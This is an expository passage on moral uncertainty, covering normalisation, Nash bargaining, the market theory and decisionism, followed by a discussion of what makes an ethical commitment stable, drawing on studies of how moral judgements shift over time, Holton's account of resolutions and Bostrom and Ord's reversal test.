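Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest repairing either method by setting the scale using only options that no other option *dominates*. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. Both cash and the disease programme dominate the rat experiments, so the experiments don't affect the scale and Abdullah's choice stays the same.

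However, a hopeless option can easily escape domination. Suppose the migraine research would help people slightly more than cash transfers would, so that it scores 10.1 instead of 0 on the humans-only theory. No other option now dominates it. The range of scores on the all-species theory returns to 70, and cash beats the disease programme by 0.92 to 0.91, while the migraine research gets only 0.5. The research still decides which of the other two options wins, although it loses heavily under the rule itself. That heavy loss counts against treating it as a serious contender because it is best on one theory.

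Normalising over all possible options would stop the scale from depending on who applies. Gustafsson points out that this fails for theories without an upper limit. For example, total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's happiness, has no best possible option, because there could always be more happiness. To calculate a variance over infinitely many options, we need weights like those for the Borda rule, and we would again have to explain where the weights come from.

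Abdullah may not need normalisation. His theories seem to agree about the value of human welfare and differ only about animals, like Susan's theories in the chimpanzee case. If this means we can use the original numbers unchanged, cash and leaflets average 10 each, the disease programme averages 12 and the rat experiments average −25. The rat experiments' average does not affect the others.

### Taking choices singly or together

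Another way to avoid a common scale is to imagine that each theory has a representative who bargains with the others over what the agent will do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore a version that uses John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. It starts from a *disagreement point*, the value on each theory of failing to reach a deal. For every option, including lotteries between options, the agent works out how much better it is than the disagreement point on each theory. She raises each gain to the power of her credence in the theory, multiplies the results and chooses the option with the largest product.

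Doubling all of a theory's values multiplies every product by the same amount, so the scale doesn't matter. Splitting a theory in two doesn't matter either, because *x* to the power 0.3 times *x* to the power 0.3 is *x* to the power 0.6. But there is no actual negotiation that could break down, so we have to choose the disagreement point ourselves. If we choose the worst available value on each theory, Abdullah's problem returns. With the rat experiments on the list, cash gains 60 and 10 (a product of 600) and the disease programme gains 65 and 9 (a product of 585), so cash wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's repair is again to ignore dominated options.

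They raise a harder problem with the case of Jenny, who has two unrelated decisions to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. According to total utilitarianism, it is slightly better to kill the one person and much better to give the money to reduce extinction risk. According to common-sense morality, it is much worse to kill and slightly better to help the homeless.

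| What Jenny does | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, give to extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, give to extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, give to the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, give to the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Suppose she takes the decisions one at a time. In the first, killing is 1 point better on utilitarianism and 19 points worse on common-sense morality. If she kills with probability *q*, the gains over the worst option are *q* and 19(1 − *q*). Their product is largest when *q* is one half, and this would be true whatever positive number replaced 19. So she should toss a coin, and by the same reasoning she should toss another for the money. Each row of the table then has a probability of one quarter, and the average is 0 on both theories.

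If she takes the decisions together, she can compare all four rows. The worst value among the undominated options is −10 on each theory, so letting two die and giving to extinction risk gains 19 on both. No other option or lottery has a larger product of gains. She should choose this compromise, which is worth 9 on each theory, compared with 0 for the two coin tosses. The advice therefore depends on whether she is given one form or two, and it is worse on both theories when she is given two.

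Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this on two conditions. The first is that each theory treats the decisions as separable, so that the value of a pair of choices is the sum of their individual values. The numbers in the table meet this condition. On utilitarianism, killing is worth 0.5 and letting two die −0.5, while extinction risk is worth 9.5 and the homeless −9.5. On common-sense morality, letting two die is worth 9.5 and killing −9.5, while the homeless are worth 0.5 and extinction risk −0.5. When the decisions are taken separately, letting two die averages 4.5 against −4.5 for killing, and extinction risk averages 4.5 against −4.5 for the homeless. The best choices in the two decisions add up to 9, which is also the value of the best of the four rows. If the decisions were not separable, perhaps because Jenny would owe the money to the dead man's family, she would have good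 reason to consider them together.

The other condition is that she keeps one scale for both decisions. If she normalises each separately, the 1-point difference and the 19-point difference both become a difference of 1, and she faces two ties. The rule then permits her to kill one person and give to the homeless, a combination worth −9 on both theories. Harry Lloyd has also pointed out that the normalised rule has this problem, which decision theorists call the problem of "small worlds". The marksman's threshold in the two-skiers case caused trouble for a related reason, because its verdict on two shots was not the sum of its verdicts on each.

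Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a serious objection to bargaining that its recommendations depend on how decisions are grouped. In principle an agent could consider all the decisions of her life together, but nobody can do that in practice, and they see no reason to prefer one way of dividing a life into smaller problems over another.

### A defence of bargaining

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think there is a privileged way to describe a choice. They suggest that an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now, a view they call *decisionism*. Nobody can plan the rest of her life in every detail, but almost anyone in Jenny's position could decide on any of the four rows. So on this view she should take the two decisions together and choose the compromise, even if the decisions arrive on separate forms.

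Their own theory treats moral uncertainty like a market. Each moral theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals, and the disagreement point is what happens if each spends its own share. Suppose Jane is giving away her fortune. Her credence is 0.6 in a theory on which deworming children does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory on which the reverse holds. The representatives have no deal to make, so on the market theory she should give 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. If the two moral theories share a scale, maximising expected choiceworthiness would instead mean giving everything to deworming, which is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 per dollar, compared with 2.6 for soup kitchens.

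Many people would rather split the money, and Kaczmarek and colleagues see it as an advantage that their theory agrees. Their theory also avoids waste. Suppose instead that Jane is evenly divided between a moral theory on which she should fund a fertility programme and one on which she should fund contraception. Two equal donations would cancel out and be worth 0 on both moral theories, so both representatives would gain from a deal to give everything to a malaria charity, which is worth 3 on each.

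Decisionism is a reasonable answer to someone who merely presents Jenny's decisions separately, since what she is capable of deciding does not depend on the number of forms. It helps less if she learns about the money only after deciding whether to kill. She can't plan for a choice she doesn't know about, so in the first decision the bargaining rule treats a 1-point stake and a 19-point stake alike. With a common scale, maximising expected choiceworthiness would have required her not to kill.

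The market theory has a similar difficulty with small indivisible gifts. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two versions for choices that the agent cannot split. In the first, the representatives hold a lottery with chances equal to the agent's credences. In the second, the agent takes the option most likely to win that lottery. Suppose Jane has ten vouchers, each of which must go entirely to deworming or to soup kitchens. If she has them all at once, she can give six to deworming and four to soup kitchens. If they arrive unannounced, one a month, the second version sends every voucher to deworming. The first version would send about six there on average, but it could also require her to push a man in front of a trolley because that option won a lottery in which it had a 10% chance. The three philosophers disagree about whether that is acceptable.

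### Judging a choice or a plan

Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts* abandons his earlier defence of My Favourite Theory because of a problem about time. Suppose the director of a charity has a credence of 0.5 in each of two moral theories. She knows that a new paper contains a good argument for one of them and that reading it will raise her credence in that theory to 0.6, but she doesn't know which theory it favours. After reading it, she will choose between two programmes. The *partisan* programme is worth 5 on the theory that the paper favours and 1 on the other. The *compromise* is worth 4 on both.

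After she reads the paper, My Favourite Theory will require her to choose the partisan programme, whichever theory the paper supports. Her current credence that T1 is true and the paper supports it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing by her credence of 0.5 in T1 gives a probability of 0.6 that the paper supports T1 if T1 is true. The expected value of this policy on T1 is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and by symmetry it is the same on T2. Always choosing the compromise would have a value of 4 on both. So she can be certain, before reading the paper, that following My Favourite Theory has a lower expected value than always choosing the compromise, whichever theory is true.

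The result holds for any shift smaller than 0.25. It also holds without the odd feature that the paper determines which programmes she will be offered. In a more complicated version, a random event determines the offers, and with a shift of 0.1, My Favourite Theory's plan is worth 5.3 on both theories while an alternative is worth 6.

My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and both kinds of normalisation also lead to the partisan programme. With only two options, normalisation removes every difference between the theories except which option each ranks first, so the one ranked first by the theory with credence 0.6 is chosen. But some of these rules lead to a different choice if the director applies them to whole plans before she reads the paper.

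| Plan | Value on T1 | Value on T2 | Average with equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always partisan | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.33 |
| Always compromise | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| Partisan only if the paper supports T1 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.50 |
| Partisan only if the paper supports T2 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 0.50 |

Equalising ranges and the Borda rule now both favour the compromise. My Favourite Theory, with its two theories tied, allows either of the last two plans but not the first, which she will carry out if she waits to decide.

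An obvious fix is for her to choose a plan now and stick to it, which decision theorists call resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that she would have to ignore moral evidence she gets after making the plan, which does not seem conscientious. He also sees no clear reason why the moment when she made the plan should count for more than later ones. By the time she chooses, the programmes she would have been offered after a different paper are no longer available, and he thinks they should not affect what she does.

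He argues that every rule without a common scale will face this problem. Without such a scale, we can say only that two theories disagree about her later choice and that one is slightly more credible. She seems to have no option but to follow the more credible one, and doing that every time produces the inferior plan.

Nash bargaining has the same problem, though it does slightly better. Once she has read the paper, it recommends a lottery with a 60% chance of the partisan programme. On T1 this lottery is worth 4.6 when the paper supports T1 and 2.2 when it supports T2, or 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 3.64 overall, which is still below 4. Decisionism allows her to bargain over whole plans before she reads the paper, since she is capable of deciding on one, and the representatives would then agree to the compromise. But after reading it she is capable of deciding again, and bargaining over her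 remaining options leads back to the lottery. The earlier deal helps only if she keeps to it, so defenders of bargaining also need to explain why she should.

If the theories' units are comparable one for one, expected choiceworthiness recommends the compromise at both times, because after reading the paper she values the partisan programme at 3.4 and the compromise at 4. If they are not, she can still stipulate an exchange rate. Suppose she counts each unit on T2 as worth ten on T1. She will then choose the partisan programme only if the paper supports T2. That plan is worth 2.8 on T1 and 4.6 on T2, and no alternative is better on both. Gustafsson shows that any exchange rate will keep her from choosing a plan that is worse on every theory than another available plan, as long as she keeps the rate fixed.

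The exchange rate may still be arbitrary, and Gustafsson doubts that a universal scale of moral value would help. If there were such a scale, two versions of utilitarianism could agree about every choice but differ in how much everything mattered. The usual arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to believe one version rather than the other, so the agent's credences in them would be arbitrary, even if the exchange rate were not. He still thinks that maximising expected choiceworthiness might be the best approach available. An agent who follows it without a natural common scale has to choose a rate that she cannot fully justify, and then keep it even when a different one would suit her better.

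## What makes an ethical commitment stable

An ethical commitment is of little use to an agent who drops it whenever another would suit her better, and the same is true of an exchange rate between moral theories. If a doctor has resolved never to deceive her patients but reconsiders with each patient, they can't rely on her. But it would also be odd for her to keep the resolution no matter what she learned.

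People call a commitment stable for at least four reasons, and it can be stable in one way and not in another:

- **Across wordings.** A civil servant who rewrites every case in the same official language will give one verdict on the "kill" and "save" versions. Next month he may give a different one.
- **Over time.** A woman has opposed euthanasia for thirty years, during which everyone around her has called it killing. The first time somebody describes it to her as help with dying, she is in favour.
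- **Under argument.** A professor of business ethics can answer every defence of insider trading, and then trades on a tip from his brother-in-law.
- **Under pressure.** A witness refuses to lie for a gang that threatens her, although a clever friend could talk her into it in an afternoon.

Only stability under redescription is always desirable. People learn things over time and from arguments, and even pressure can introduce a relevant fact. If a gang threatens a witness's children, for example, she may have a good reason to lie.

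None of this makes a commitment true. An inquisitor may believe all his life that he ought to burn heretics, however the act is described, whatever arguments he hears, and even at some risk to himself.

The inquisitor may hold firm under argument only because he doesn't listen. From the outside, he can look just like someone who has heard the objections and found answers to them. The two would respond differently to a good objection, so it helps to ask them what would change their minds. The doctor might say that she would deceive a patient on the telephone if the patient's violent husband were listening, while the inquisitor may have no answer.

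### The same question a week later

Most research on framing compares answers given on one occasion. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong instead gave 288 people six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five, and gave them the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. They changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise. Participants rated each act from 1 (the agent definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not).

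The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the first set predicted the second perfectly and 0 that it did not predict it at all. About 49% of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, so that someone who had thought the agent should act now thought he should not, or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they were not mostly small shifts around the midpoint.

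The reversals were spread across many participants rather than coming mostly from a few. About 54% of participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts, close to the roughly 59% expected if reversals had been distributed at random among them at the rates found for each dilemma.

A change of mind is welcome if the person has thought of a new reason. To test for this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third session after another week. They expected a change based on a reason to last in most cases, but people who had reversed a verdict between the first two sessions were more likely than others to reverse it between the second and third. People who scored higher on tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness were not consistently more likely to change. Only 16% of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any of the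 dilemmas, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

None of these checks is decisive, since people often don't know why they changed their minds, and someone thinking hard about a dilemma may change her mind twice. Together, though, the checks make it unlikely that reasons explain most of the changes. The instability also doesn't seem to be limited to dilemmas. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two questionnaires about general moral views were about as stable as judgements about dilemmas.

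Some of the change in participants' ratings must be measurement error. A participant may misread a story, click on the wrong number, or be unsure how a 2 differs from a 3. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that real-life judgements could be much steadier than their figures suggest.

*On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) helps to show how much error there might be. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their details reordered. In one easy pair, the first patient would gain more years of life, could work more hours afterwards, had an elderly relative to support and was less obese. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain five more years of life and had one more relative to support, while the second had waited two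 years longer and could work 20 more hours a week.

In the larger of the two experiments, which had 52 participants, people made their own usual choice more than 99% of the time in the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% of the time in the hard pairs. Someone who departs from her usual choice 14% of the time will give different answers about 24% of the time when asked the same question twice, so choices in the hard pairs are not obviously steadier than answers to the dilemmas. Participants also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials.

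Carelessness and slips of the finger would have affected the easy pairs too, so they can't explain much of the difference. Small errors of judgement might. Someone who slightly misjudges the importance of waiting time will still choose correctly when everything else favours one patient, but the same mistake can change a close decision. Consistent with this, Boerstler and colleagues found that people were least stable when their other choices suggested they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

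They also mention the possibility that people were indifferent between such patients and picked either, in which case their answers would vary although their view stayed the same. This is plausible for the kidney decisions, where participants had to choose a patient, but less so for the dilemmas, where people could have chosen a midpoint labelled "Neither" and instead moved from one side of the scale to the other.

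A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), shows why it is hard to separate learning from noise. It analysed the choices of 404 people over three to five sessions and estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact about the patients in each session. People departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Some came to rely increasingly on the fact that had mattered most to them at the start. They may have been working out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which, a problem both for anyone training an AI system to follow people's moral views and for people looking back on their own verdicts without a record of their reasons.

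### Deciding in advance

If moral judgements change this much in a fortnight, a person who wants to act steadily can't simply rely on her latest one. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions settle what to do in a way that beliefs and desires don't. A traveller who has decided on the nine o'clock train stops comparing trains and starts packing, and a friend can arrange to meet her. Because reopening decisions takes time and effort, people need habits about when to do so. Bratman's two-tier approach judges these habits by how well they serve a person in the long run, and a particular failure to reconsider by whether it comes from a good habit.

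Richard Holton extends this idea to temptation. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he defines a resolution as an intention that is partly meant to defeat contrary inclinations the person expects to have. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* gives the example of a cook who intends to make pizza rather than pasta. This intention is not a resolution, because the cook does not expect to have to resist anything. On Holton's account, a person is weak-willed when she unreasonably revises a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat.

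Suppose that Ruth, a building inspector, has promised never to take bribes. A developer whose flats she will inspect next month offers her a week in his holiday cottage as "a little gift for all your patience". Ruth ordinarily has a credence of 0.8 that accepting such an offer would be wrong, but while the developer is talking, her credence falls to 0.3. Let accepting have a choiceworthiness of 1 if it is permissible and −2 if it is wrong, and let refusing have 0. The expected choiceworthiness of accepting is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.4 ordinarily, but 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = +0.1 while he is talking.

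If her credence fell because of the word "gift" and the thought of the sea, she has no new evidence and ought to correct it. But she would have to do so with the same judgement that the offer has just influenced. Her promise means she doesn't have to correct her credence before deciding what to do. She made the promise when her credence was 0.8, knowing that people would make attractive offers, and she can keep it even as her credence goes up and down during the conversation.

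The developer has suggested that Ruth can accept the cottage without giving up her promise, because it is a gift and not a bribe. Some gifts aren't bribes, so she has to think about this, but she can answer it by looking at the facts. Whichever word he uses, he needs a favourable report from her, the week's stay is worth several hundred pounds, and he would not have offered it to an inspector from another town.

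Ruth would find it easier if she had promised in terms of such facts from the start: "I accept nothing worth more than a cup of coffee from anyone whose building I inspect." If she promised only not to take bribes, the developer could argue about what counts as a bribe. Even the more specific promise will not cover every case. If an old friend gives Ruth a wedding present and a year later applies to convert his loft, that is a new kind of case rather than a new description of the old one. She should think about it, and perhaps pass the file to a colleague.

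### Firmness and stubbornness

One objection is that this lets people make an act reasonable just by deciding to do it, which surely nobody can do. Holton imagines a young smoker who would do well to give up soon, though no single cigarette will do her much harm. She seems to have a reason to refuse this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop today, but not if she has resolved to stop next week.

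Holton replies that a resolution is a reason against *reconsidering*, not an extra reason for the act. If the smoker does reconsider, her resolution becomes one consideration among many, and she may rightly decide to smoke. His lecture notes, *Strength of Will* (2009), distinguish two principles. Under the weaker one, I shouldn't form an intention if I believe I ought to reconsider and revise it when the time comes. Under the stronger one, I shouldn't form an intention if I believe I ought to revise it *if* I reconsider. The smoker's resolution may violate the stronger principle but not the weaker, as long as she has good reason not to reconsider over breakfast. Ruth is better placed than the smoker because she made her promise to other people, who are entitled to expect her to keep it.

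It is also unclear why a decision not to reconsider should withstand temptation any better than the decision it protects. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) argues that temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that further reasons for holding out will not be enough. Holton relies on habit and on willpower, which he thinks tires like a muscle. His evidence that willpower tires came from experiments in which people who had resisted chocolate gave up sooner on a puzzle, but later attempts to replicate such effects have often failed. Habit seems the safer explanation, along with arrangements that don't depend on willpower, such as an office rule that Ruth must report every offer.

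A more serious objection is that Holton's account permits stubbornness. He agrees that persisting is sometimes wrong. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, she should drink. For Holton, strength of will is the *reasonable* maintenance of a resolution, and a resolution gives a person reason to resist reconsidering only when the desires it was meant to defeat are what prompt her to reconsider. If Ruth hears a new argument about gifts from someone who wants nothing from her, her promise gives her no reason to ignore it.

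This reply works for Ruth, but the inquisitor can use it too. Suppose he expects to pity the person at the stake, sees this pity as a temptation, and resolves in advance not to let it move him. Like Ruth, he then has an intention meant to defeat a contrary inclination. Holton defends willpower on the pragmatic ground that people who have it tend to do better at achieving their long-term goals, and that may well be true of inquisitors.

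The two cases differ in what the inclination responds to. Ruth's wish for a week by the sea has no bearing on whether inspectors may take gifts from developers, so she loses no evidence by ignoring it. The inquisitor's pity is a response to another person's agony, which is about as relevant as anything could be to whether burning people is right, so he ignores a moral reason when he blocks it out. Before someone resolves to ignore a feeling, she should therefore ask whether it might be a response to something about the people her act will affect.

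Ruth can also choose when to reconsider her promise. If she suspects that it is too strict, she can think about it on a Sunday, when nobody is offering her anything, and discuss it with someone who has no stake in her answer. If she is willing to do this, she isn't being stubborn when she refuses to reconsider in the developer's office. But an agent has to consider some reasons immediately, such as the inquisitor's pity.

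### Reversing the question

People can also be firm in a judgement because they are used to things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a check for status quo bias, which it defines as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. Its main example is a safe genetic treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people believe the overall consequences would be bad, but few of them would want to make everyone *less* intelligent. So they seem to think that human intelligence happens to be at just the right level.

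Under the Reversal Test, someone who thinks both increasing and reducing some quantity would be bad has to explain why the present amount is best. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. Most quantities could take a wide range of values, and it would be a coincidence if the present one were better than those on either side.

The costs of a change can sometimes justify staying as we are. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would mean replacing clothes, doors and cars for no obvious benefit. Bostrom and Ord add a Double Reversal Test to deal with such costs. In it, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. A permanent gene therapy would raise intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Years later the poison starts to disappear. In the table, the present average is 100 and, for illustration, the poison and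 the therapy each change it by 5.

| | No poison in the water | Poison in the water |
|---|---|---|
| No therapy | 100 | 95 |
| Therapy | 105 | 100 |

Most people would use the therapy to prevent the fall to 95. When the poison clears, the average will then rise to 105, and hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to keep it at 100. So they must think that 105 is no worse than 100. Using the therapy today, without any poison, would also raise the average to 105, so they need some other reason to oppose it.

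The example works because "keeping things as they are" can mean either staying at the present level or not intervening. Today both descriptions fit the same option. Once the poison starts to clear, they fit different options, and we can see which description people were attached to.

The second scenario changes the facts of the first, so strictly it is not a reframing. Bostrom and Ord claim that the differences are too slight to matter when assessing the *consequences*, which is all their tests cover. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to alter human genes can still object to the therapy. The tests also need a quantity that can go up or down, so they don't apply to Ruth's refusal of bribes. They could apply if her office had a £20 limit on gifts from the public. If she opposes both raising it to £40 and lowering it to zero, she should be able to explain why £20 is better. She might reply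 that everybody knows the figure and that any change would invite haggling. If she can say only that it has always been £20, she should be less sure of her view.

A view can pass the test and still be wrong. Bostrom and Ord suggest that the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass, because he objects to genetic enhancement and also seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. Passing would clear him of one bias, but his argument would still have to be judged on its merits.

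Failing the reversal test is not conclusive either. Clarke argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) that there is another way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think. Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) that preferring the status quo is sometimes fully rational, because it can be reasonable to favour valuable things that already exist. For example, a village might reasonably keep its old oak while recognising that a replacement would be slightly finer. If Nebel is right, something's already existing can be a morally relevant difference.

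As in within-subject experiments, people who compare two versions of a question may also give matching answers only to appear consistent, and a reader of the story about the poisoned water can tell which answer it is leading to. Matching answers are better evidence when people don't notice the connection, which is why the researchers who repeated their dilemmas and kidney cases disguised them. Ruth could ask a colleague to mix some old cases in with new ones, changing the names and calling some offers "hospitality" and others "payments". She should also write down her reasons, because it is easier to repeat a verdict than to find that the same reasons support it both times.

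### What should change a commitment

These cases suggest that a commitment is stable in the sense worth wanting if it changes with morally relevant reasons and not with presentation. Ruth meets this test if she gives the same answer to "gift" and "bribe" but would think again about the loft conversion. The inquisitor is constant but fails it, because his victims' suffering makes no difference to him. People who reverse their verdict on a dilemma from one week to the next for no reason they can find also fail it, even if the wording stayed the same.

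The criterion allows a new description to change someone's mind by drawing her attention to a reason, as happens to the mother-in-law in Iris Murdoch's example, provided that the reason still moves her under the old description. If a woman who has always heard euthanasia called killing accepts it when it is called "help with dying", but changes her mind back as soon as someone calls it killing again, the new phrase probably influenced her more than any reason did.

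An ethical commitment can be stable without certainty. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that eating meat is wrong may resolve not to eat it, and keep to that resolution while her credence drifts between 0.5 and 0.7. She should reopen the question if she learns something important about animals, or if her credence falls and stays low after she has thought calmly about why.

What counts as a relevant reason is a moral question, so the inquisitor can say that pity is a distraction and that he does respond to the relevant reasons, which are those about the heretic's soul. We can't refute him by pointing out that he is unstable, so we have to argue that the heretic's pain matters, and he has to be willing to listen.
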